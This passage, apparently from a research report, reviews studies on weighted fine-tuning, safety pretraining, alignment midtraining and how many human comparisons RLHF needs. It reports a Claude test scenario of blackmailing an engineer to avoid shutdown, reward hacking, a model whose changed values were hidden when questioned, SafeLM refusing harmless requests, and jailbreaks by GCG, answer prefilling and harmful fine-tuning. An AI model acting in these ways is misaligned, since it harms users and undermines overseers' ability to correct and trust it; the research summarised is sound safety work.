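Park and colleagues argue from theory for another explanation, which may carry over to text. The weights are always positive, so training can raise the probability of every action in the data, good or bad. For example, the model still learns to write a toxic sentence that has a weight of 0.37.

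Weighting can work in pretraining when the scores are well spread. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities, such as educational value, and trained a small model to turn the comparisons into ratings. They rated 260 billion tokens and drew 30 billion of them to train models with 1.3 billion parameters. A document's chance of selection was proportional to $\exp(s/\tau)$, where $s$ is its rating and $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$. Drawing text this way has much the same effect as weighting it.

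With $\tau = 2$ and ratings for educational value, the model scored 1.8% higher on ten ability tests than one trained on a random selection, about the gain from 50% more training. Models trained on only the top-rated documents did very well on some tests and badly on others. No document could be drawn twice, so none could dominate as the single good passage does in the worked example. Because these tests measured ability, the results don't establish that weighting would make a model less toxic or more honest.

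The project used little human judgement. To check GPT-3.5-turbo, the researchers picked 80 clear-cut documents for each quality, which would take about 27 hours in total at five minutes a document. The model agreed with the researchers on at least 92% of the document pairs.

### Is choosing good demonstrations a form of reinforcement learning?

In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue that SFT on hand-picked responses, as well as imitating those responses, optimises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. They apply older mathematics to fine-tuning.

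Suppose a curator accepts or rejects each response $y$, so that $R(y)$ is 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning would maximise the chance that the model's own response is acceptable:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)]$$

The existing responses came from some other source $\pi_{ref}$, such as people or an older model. To use them, the developer corrects for how much more or less likely the new model is to write each one:

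$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{ref}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

Any positive number $u$ satisfies $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{ref}}\left[R(y)\log\pi(y)\right] + \text{constant}$$

Rejected responses have $R = 0$ and drop out. What remains, apart from a constant factor, is ordinary SFT on the accepted ones.

The bound is exact when the model matches the source of the data. If training starts from that match, any rise in the bound guarantees at least as large a rise in $J$. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the source. When an accepted response is twice as likely under the model as under the source, the true ratio is 2 and the bound uses 1.69. When the true ratio is 10, the bound uses only 3.3.

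Qin and Springenberg use two levers to illustrate the drawback of keeping only successes. The left lever pays out half the time and the right one always does. Someone pulls each equally often, and a curator keeps the pulls that paid. Two-thirds of the kept pulls are of the right lever, so a model that imitates them still chooses the left lever a third of the time. It wins 5/6 of the time, up from 3/4 in the original data. Always pulling the right lever would win every time, but the evidence that only the left lever fails was in the discarded pulls.

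The proposed remedy, importance-weighted SFT, weights each accepted response by how probable it is under the current model relative to the source. These weights change as the model learns. In the lever example, they increasingly favour the right lever until the model never pulls the left one. The ratios can become enormous, so the method limits them.

They tested it on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the original model solved 8, the model trained with ordinary SFT solved 17, and the model trained with the weighted version solved 20. A gain of three problems over ordinary SFT is weak evidence that the weighting helps. The researchers also didn't have Gemini's probabilities and used the starting model's instead, so the theory doesn't strictly cover the experiment.

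Importance weighting can be risky for anyone who wants an aligned assistant. In a rerun reported in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), it raised the AIME 2024 score from 11.25% to 17.64% but lowered a score for following instructions from 73.94% to 43.92%.

Graded scores can carry more information than acceptance alone. Qin and Springenberg trained simulated robots on runs of mixed quality. On all three movement tasks, repeating the better runs in the training data worked better than treating all accepted runs alike. On one task, the score rose from 58.8 to 66.2. Repeating the better runs didn't help when all the data came from experts. An expert who has already read a response could probably grade it in little extra time, and the grade is useful if quality varies.

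The evidence from language models is mixed. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated conversations that GPT-4o had graded. Their simplest method weighted each conversation by its grade. On science questions, with written-out reasoning, it answered 91.6% correctly, compared with 81.9% for training only on the best conversations. On another set of science questions, without the reasoning, it answered 77.3% correctly, compared with 79.7% for training only on the best conversations. A version that first rescaled the grades for each question was the most accurate method in 7 of 12 comparisons.

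*DRIFT* reports that, on tasks with several turns, weighted SFT on conversations from a fixed model matched or beat reinforcement learning on fresh responses. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), SFT on corrected and retracted statements made a model less likely to state falsehoods, but in one test the reduction was less than a third of what reinforcement learning achieved. That comparison used a single SFT run with much less data than the reinforcement learning had.

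### What if the behaviour isn't in the data?

A weight can only multiply text that is already in the dataset. If no passage shows an AI agent admitting, unasked, that it broke a test it was supposed to fix, the formula has no term for that behaviour, whatever the value of $\beta$. A dataset's coverage is the range of situations and responses it contains. Qin and Springenberg's derivation depends on coverage, because the second equation for $J$ holds only if the source could have written anything the new model might write.

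A neural network can generalise, so it may show a behaviour that is missing from the text it was trained on. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT pulls a model's expected quality towards the average of the selected examples, but notes that this doesn't limit its performance on unseen prompts. Still, the experts' scores provide no direct information about behaviour that appears nowhere in the text.

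Weighting works almost as badly when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 passages in a million show the agent admitting a mistake, and the developer wants them to make up 10% of the training weight. Each needs a weight of about 11,000. This reduces the effective sample size from a million passages to roughly 1,000, and the model will probably memorise the ten. Experts would do better to write new examples. At 30 minutes each, 100 examples take 50 hours.

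Park and colleagues found that the breadth of the data can matter more than its quality. They added random errors to an expert's actions, which made the data worse but took the simulated robot into more situations, and performance generally improved. Their robots failed mostly in situations the data hadn't covered, where perfect examples of other situations were little use. A corpus of flawless conversations may have the same weakness if nothing in it goes wrong.

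*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning on fresh responses gives a model no useful signal if none of those responses succeed, whereas a demonstration provides one immediately. But SFT can narrow the range of responses a model produces, so *TailSFT* (2026) filters the demonstrations to preserve that range for later reinforcement learning.

Some newer weighting schemes give less weight to demonstrations that are unlikely under the model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) argues that SFT generalises badly because it pushes too hard on responses to which the model assigns low probability. It proposes multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for that token. That may suit mathematics, where an odd solution is often just badly worded. But an expert usually writes a safety demonstration because the model wouldn't have behaved that way, and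 this multiplier would give the least weight to the tokens the model was least likely to produce.

### Labels that last and labels that age

The developer can reuse a label on a fixed document to filter the data for one training run, tag it for the next and weight it for a third, or to try ten values of $\beta$, without asking the experts for more labels. Wettig and colleagues rated their corpus using 520 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, then used the same ratings both to select text and to set the order in which a model was trained on it.

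Labels on a model's own responses go out of date faster. Once the model has stopped making a certain mistake, more labels on that mistake teach it little, and the old responses contain no examples of the mistakes it makes now. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the standard method of reinforcement learning needs new responses after every update.

The ratio $\pi/\pi_{ref}$ can correct for the change in principle, but small changes per token compound over a long response. If training has made every token of one old 200-token response 2% more likely and every token of another 2% less likely, their ratios are 52 and 0.018. The first response then counts almost 3,000 times as much as the second, and the effective sample size collapses again. Limiting the ratios prevents this but makes the correction less accurate.

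Training only on the successful responses avoids the ratios, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that it also keeps the model close to the old data, which limits how far the model can improve before it needs new data. Old data can remain useful for a while. When Peng and colleagues trained simulated robots on a longer history of past attempts, training stayed stable but progress could be slower.

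Reuse can considerably change how many expert hours each model needs. If 1,000 hours of document labels are used for five training runs, that is 200 hours per run. If experts instead spend 1,000 hours comparing one model's outputs, and half of those comparisons need replacing for each of the next four models, the total is 3,000 hours, or 600 per model. The true replacement rate depends on how much the models change, and a reward model trained on old comparisons can extend their use by scoring new responses.

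Document labels can also go out of date. New web text contains new slang and new kinds of harm, and if the labelling rule changes, the experts may have to judge some documents again. They should therefore record the reason for each label so that a later team can tell which labels still apply.

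## Do the gains from pretraining survive larger models and later training?

Changing the pretraining text is only worthwhile if the finished assistant behaves better. The 2023 tagging experiment couldn't test this, because its models had only 124 million parameters and were never trained to be assistants. Since 2025, four studies have tested larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, before and after post-training.

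Most of the gains survived, though some shrank. Models learned to refuse harmful requests mostly through post-training, and safer pretraining text made the refusals harder to break. In still larger models, researchers have added text only late in training, and their results conflict.

There is some reason to expect the effects of pretraining to survive later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was far more robust.

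### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 600 billion tokens. GPT-4o-mini scored sample web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the team trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these scores. The classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored the corpus, and the team used the higher of the two scores to miss fewer harmful pages.

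A Llama model rewrote harmful pages into 100 billion tokens of text that explained the harm. For example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The team turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why, then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics. It also scattered the warning token described earlier through harmful text.

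After pretraining, every model received the same kind of instruction training, including examples of refusals. The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. SafeBeam is a search method that uses the warning token to steer the model's writing.

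| | Before post-training | After post-training | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues also added the changes one at a time and measured compliance after the mathematics training. Keeping only the safest pages raised compliance from 38.8% to 43.8%, which fits the earlier evidence that removing toxic text can make a model harder to correct. Compliance then fell to 33.6% when they added the rewritten pages, 25.1% with the refusals and 23.0% with the ethics articles. They credit the ethics articles with the largest gain, but these figures show a drop of only 2.1 percentage points from that step, the smallest of the three.

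Compliance also depended on when the tags were introduced. After the mathematics training, it was about 30% when the team added the tags only during instruction training, and about 8% when the tags were there from pretraining onwards. General ability was about the same as with ordinary pretraining.

### Was the model as robust as the paper claims?

Maini and colleagues describe the rise in compliance after mathematics training as "only a marginal increase". A critic on an online forum objected that the safety-pretrained model's rise from 0.7% to 23.0% was not marginal, and the paper's figures support the critic. The paper also reports that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, when it rose about 24-fold.

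The critic then compared the last column with the first. Mathematics training returned the ordinary model to 88% of its original rate and the safety-pretrained model to 80%, so the critic concluded that safety pretraining had mostly given the model a lower starting point. This argument is weaker because the two columns come from different tests. The models completed harmful passages before post-training and answered requests as assistants afterwards.

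The second and third columns do use the same tests. After mathematics training, the safety-pretrained model complied about 40% less often than the ordinary one, and 79% less often when it also used SafeBeam. The benefit of safety pretraining therefore lasted, but the model was still easy to damage by accident.

A later outside test was less favourable. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the released model, SafeLM, on harmful answers. SafeLM then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% even when it used SafeBeam.

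SafeLM also refused harmless requests, including one for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and one for a nappy advertisement. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in unnecessary refusals in their own test. SafeLM scored 13% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 27% for the outside team's ordinary model. The outside team, Li, Tang and colleagues, was promoting a rival method, and its ordinary model had different instruction training, which could explain part of the IFEval gap.

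### When should the safety material begin?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, five of the same researchers later reused the rewritten pages, refusals and tags, and again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model trained on this material from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth trained on safe text throughout.

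The best starting point depended on the decoding method used with the finished model. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely candidates, favouring the likelier ones. SafeBeam keeps ten drafts going at once. At each step it extends the drafts in several ways and checks the probability the model assigns to the warning token coming next. It discards the half of the extended drafts where that probability is highest, then keeps the most likely of the rest.

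With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before and after instruction training. After further training on mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest. With SafeBeam, the model that started at the beginning was the safest at all three stages.

The result for SafeBeam is easier to explain. The search works only as well as the model predicts the warning token, and including the token throughout pretraining gives the model more training in predicting it. The researchers tested this by training simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity. The classifiers did best when the tags had been in the pretraining data from the start.

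Ordinary sampling makes no special use of the warning token, so this practice helps less. The researchers suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts first, because safety material can then build on what it already knows. A model that sees the material too early may learn only shallow rules, such as refusing anything that contains certain words. They did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that starting early exposes the model to more of the tagged harmful text, which SafeBeam can steer away from but ordinary sampling can't.

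The amount of safety material also varied with the starting point. A model that started at 60% had only 240 billion training tokens left that could include any. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because more material did not consistently make the models safer.

One result complicates the advice to start early with SafeBeam. The team attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for odd-looking text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The SafeBeam models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this attack much better than the one that started at the beginning. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

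Timing had little effect on ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2% for the model that started at once, 36.7% for the one that started 20% of the way through pretraining, 35.6% for the one that started at 60%, and 36.1% for the one trained only on safe text. A developer that uses ordinary sampling could reasonably wait until the 20% point. But these are small models, and the study should be repeated at a larger scale before anyone relies on the exact percentage.

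### Changing how the corpus portrays AI

Tice and colleagues tested for a different kind of misconduct, in which an AI system deceives people or tries to gain power. Before post-training, training on invented documents about well-behaved AI systems had reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. The invented documents made up about 1% of the total. They included news stories, research papers and science fiction, and often showed an AI considering a harmful action and choosing a better one.

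The team had these documents written to match the test. For each of 2,671 test questions, the model saw an average of about 2,800 documents about AI systems that made the right choice in a similar situation, which is close to teaching it the answers. But the team commissioned no documents for another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks. Misaligned choices on those questions still fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned something more general.

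The models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. The gap was 25 percentage points, compared with 36 before post-training.

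Post-training sometimes made the better model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which covered topics such as toxic language and dangerous information, and the test, which covered deception and power-seeking. This mismatch also makes pretraining look stronger relative to post-training. Post-training data about deception might have closed much of the gap.

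The team got most of the benefit without pretraining a new model, by training a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from invented documents. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen eleven times as many invented tokens spread throughout its training. A full run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, so trying out new documents takes much less computing when they are added late.

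Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven tests from 49% for the ordinary model to 47% when they were introduced late and 45% when they were included throughout. The largest drops were on two reasoning tests, where the model with documents throughout scored 11 points lower than the ordinary model.

The models were too weak for tests of realistic work with tools. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily.

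### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues argue that a model can learn to do harm from harmless text. To show this, they invented a small medical world with its own drugs and effects. The model is allowed to say what a drug does, even if it causes heart failure, because a patient might need to know. But it must not answer someone who asks which drug would cause heart failure in another person.

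A 135-million-parameter model trained on this world, without any text that answered the forbidden kind of question, could still work out the answers by reversing facts it was allowed to know. It gave the forbidden answers 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word of its reply, and 43% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of dangerous effects almost stopped this, but lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73% to 54%.

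Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short verdict after every passage of up to 100 words, marking it as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence. The training text ends after an unsafe verdict. The model learns to write these verdicts on its own text as it writes, and to stop if it has written something harmful.

The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Verdicts could appear in the pretraining text, the SFT demonstrations, or both. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under three attacks. In the first, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of the model's answer. The other two use GCG on different sets of requests.

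| Where the verdicts appeared | Attacker starts the answer | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| SFT only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Including verdicts only in pretraining either didn't help or made results worse, because the model stopped writing them after SFT on ordinary demonstrations. Including them only in SFT achieved most of the reduction in failures, and adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by between 41% and 79%. General ability fell slightly, from an average of 47.6% on six tests without verdicts to 46.8% with them.

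The method worked in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, among models trained on verdicts only during SFT, the larger ones were much better at recognising unsafe text. Pretraining still gave an advantage at 4 billion parameters, but the advantage may be smaller in widely used models, which are far larger.

The protection also depends on the developer controlling the model. When customers fine-tuned the model through the developer's service, the developer could mix in about 30 of its own examples and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. With these two measures, compliance was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 21% and 80% without them. Pretraining with verdicts is therefore a poor defence for a model whose weights anyone can download.

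### Results from larger models

Leading developers have tried adding such text in midtraining, and Anthropic uses it for its own products. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude on model-written documents about its constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems.

In one test, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, which tended to improve alignment further.

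Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave the models identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the work of Tice and colleagues, with less success. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when the models were later trained to reason, and found no clear improvement on more realistic conversations and agent tasks.

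Baines and colleagues' own experiments suggest a reason for the disagreement. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that included documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest.

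When the two principles later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

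Increasing model size did not remove the weakness, which appeared in models of 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the documents had no effect on behaviour.

The model also often broke rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. It followed two such rules 53% of the time with the documents, compared with 19% without them. The gain was smaller when the documents only described those rules and included no worked examples of them.

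Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model, training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

The charter is a simple, invented task, and most of these results come from a single training run. Still, the results fit the idea that early text has a lasting effect unless later training contradicts it. That could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results, but nobody has compared their methods directly.

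Training on documents has also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks (reward hacking) may start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their tests. This did not prevent the misalignment, and neither did Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI.

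### How much human judgement did these gains need?

Language models wrote, rewrote or labelled nearly all of the new pretraining text, and automated tests measured the results. The timing study is not in the table because it reused Maini and colleagues' data.

| | Source of the new text or labels | Source of the test results | Known human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and Llama | Automated judges | Writing instructions; reading sample pages to improve them |
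| Tice and colleagues | Six language models | Questions and answers by Claude Opus 4.5 | Choosing source texts; writing instructions |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | A 0.6-billion-parameter safety classifier | GPT-5.4-mini and a search for refusal phrases | Designing the verdicts; choosing the classifier |

Maini and colleagues' paper attributes its 10,000 training labels to GPT-4 in one place and calls them "expert-annotated" in another. The detailed account of the method names GPT-4o-mini, so the "expert" was presumably that model.

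Human experts could have done that job, since 10,000 labels at five minutes a page would take about 830 hours of a 1,000-hour budget. Their labels might have produced a better classifier and a safer model, or made no difference. None of the four studies varied the amount or quality of human judgement, so they don't measure the value of an extra expert hour. They do show that a team with good instructions and a capable language model can improve a model's behaviour without much expert labelling.

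The best evidence that careful judgement helps comes from Anthropic, although a model supplied the judgement there too. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write conversations in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. In the last step, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and revised the answer. Fine-tuning on only 3 million tokens of this data reduced misaligned behaviour to about 1% on average across three tests, compared with 19% without the last step. People decided what the constitution should say, and that affected every answer.

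Experts could read a dataset of 3 million tokens in full, which would take about 156 hours at 240 words a minute. Anthropic also tested a set of stories with 14 million tokens, which would take about 730 hours. Tice and colleagues' invented documents would take about 286,000 hours, so experts could only check a sample.

Fine-tuning examples may deserve the closest check, because so few conflicting ones were needed to undo the effect of the charter documents. At five minutes each, experts would need about 680 hours to read all 8,192 examples. A random sample of 400 would take 33 hours and find about eight conflicting examples, enough to warn the team before training.

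## How many judgements of model outputs does RLHF need?

Researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 human comparisons. Three years later, OpenAI used more than 60,000 to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Much of that difference comes from the tasks, but the number needed also depends heavily on which outputs people compare. In a 2026 experiment, fewer than 20,000 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as 200,000 ordinary ones, although the judgements came from a reward model instead of people.

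### From a backflip to an assistant

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model on the answers while the robot trained on the reward model's scores. Teaching the robot to do a backflip took under an hour of the researchers' own time. For other tasks they hired contractors, who usually answered each question in three to five seconds.

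Text takes longer to judge and needed more labels.

| Year | Task | Human judgements used for training |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Backflip | 900 comparisons of two clips |
| 2019 | Continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style | 5,000 choices among four continuations |
| 2019 | Summarising news articles or Reddit posts | 60,000 choices among four summaries |
| 2020 | Summarising Reddit posts | About 65,000 comparisons of two summaries |
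| 2022 | InstructGPT, a general assistant | 33,207 rankings of four to nine responses |

The 2019 figures come from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. For style, 20,000 labels worked no better than 5,000. Contrary to the researchers' intentions, the model trained on summarisation labels mostly copied whole sentences, probably because labellers found copied text easy to check for accuracy. Labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time.

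In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) responded by training and monitoring their labellers much more closely. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Collecting the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Its 65,000 comparisons would take about 2,200 hours at two minutes each, so the two-minute figure used earlier is realistic even for summaries of a sentence or two.

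The number of labels in the InstructGPT dataset depends heavily on whether one counts rankings or pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes turning each ranking into every possible pair, so a ranking of nine responses became 36 training comparisons. The whole set therefore held between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But nine responses can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries no more information than about 18 yes-or-no answers. Comparing this project with the 2020 one by counting pairs would greatly overstate the difference in human effort.

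### What one comparison teaches the reward model

The formula for fitting a reward model, introduced earlier, is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. With $\sigma$ written out, and scores of $r_A$ and $r_B$ for responses A and B, it is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

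Suppose the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. It predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. If an expert chooses A, training widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27, the difference between the result and the prediction. If the expert chooses B, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73, so the surprising answer has almost three times as much effect.

If A's score were 5, the model would predict that people choose A 99.3% of the time. An expert who took two minutes to confirm this would move the scores with a force of less than 0.01. Many comparisons in a randomly collected dataset are probably like this, especially once the reward model has learned the obvious distinctions.

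The formula also assumes that the chance of an odd answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. People make careless mistakes even on easy questions, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

RLHF also reinforces responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake. After enough training, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

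Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization models against the same reward model, allowing some to drift further from their starting point than others. People preferred the summaries from lightly trained models to those from the starting model. With heavier training, the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

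Measuring this effect in detail would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized responses against a small reward model and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

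The simplest way to optimize is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. For this method, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output has moved from that of the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimization cancels the improvement. The best point is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the true reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would therefore double the greatest possible gain. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

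Random error in the scores explains part of this. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A response that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be only 1 point better than average. But this kind of error would only slow the improvement, and quality eventually fell, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that there must be another cause. A likely one is that heavily optimized responses are unlike anything in the labelled data, so the reward model makes larger mistakes on them.

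More labels reduced the problem and raised the true reward, but a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the team warns that this result may depend on the settings they used.

Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality.

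### How far do more labels help?

A reward model needs a minimum number of labels to be useful. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same labels didn't help, but training once on four times as many labels helped substantially. Experts would need about 67 hours to make 2,000 comparisons. The minimum may be lower for a narrower task, as the backflip suggests, or higher with real people, whose answers are less consistent than a reward model's.

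Returns diminish beyond the minimum. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons and found that each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1%. At two minutes a comparison, the last doubling, from 32,000 to 64,000, would take more than 1,000 hours. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8% and needed no additional labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$:

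$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

According to this formula, when the number of labels is the limiting factor, going from 30,000 labels to 60,000 raises the gain by about 3%, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by about 11%. The formula also suggests that ten times as many labels justify choosing the best of roughly ten times as many responses, because the divergence in best-of-$n$ sampling grows with $\log n$.

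They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying between 600 and 300,000 labels. For the smallest reward model they trained, with consistent labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence is much stronger for diminishing returns than for this exact formula.

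Both the theory and the test use pairs chosen without any information about their quality, and the responses in the test came from one fixed model. The result therefore applies to ordinary data collection and sets no limit on how much a team could gain by choosing pairs as it learns.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) is often cited for the more pessimistic result that RLHF barely improves with more data, but the data in question are the prompts used to train the language model, which need no new human judgements. The team collected more than 200,000 prompts and used an existing reward model to score the responses. Results on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly and then levelled off, even as the reward continued to rise.

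More data for the reward model did help when Hou and colleagues tested it with about 11,000 mathematics questions and between 5 and 40 solutions to each. Performance rose almost linearly as they added questions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to existing ones. A mathematical solution is either right or wrong, so the result may not apply to matters of judgement. An expert with time for 1,000 comparisons should still probably spread them over many prompts.

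Adding training prompts can even lower performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a noticeable drop when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes it to a scarcity of good prompts.

### Why fresh outputs are worth more

A reward model trained on a language model's early responses has to score very different ones later. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the labels at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the reward model learned to penalise losing points but not to reward scoring them, so the player sometimes settled into endless rallies. The labels were simulated and error-free, so labelling mistakes can't explain the failure.

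Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting human labels only at the start of training with collecting them throughout. The timing made no difference for style. For summaries, judges preferred the model trained on labels from throughout training in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Each figure may depend on a single training run.

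*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, also found a clear advantage for fresh outputs. Neither the quality of the fixed data nor the range of responses it covered was enough to explain the gap. Models trained on fixed data were better than those trained on fresh outputs at telling which of two responses was preferable, but worse at writing good ones.

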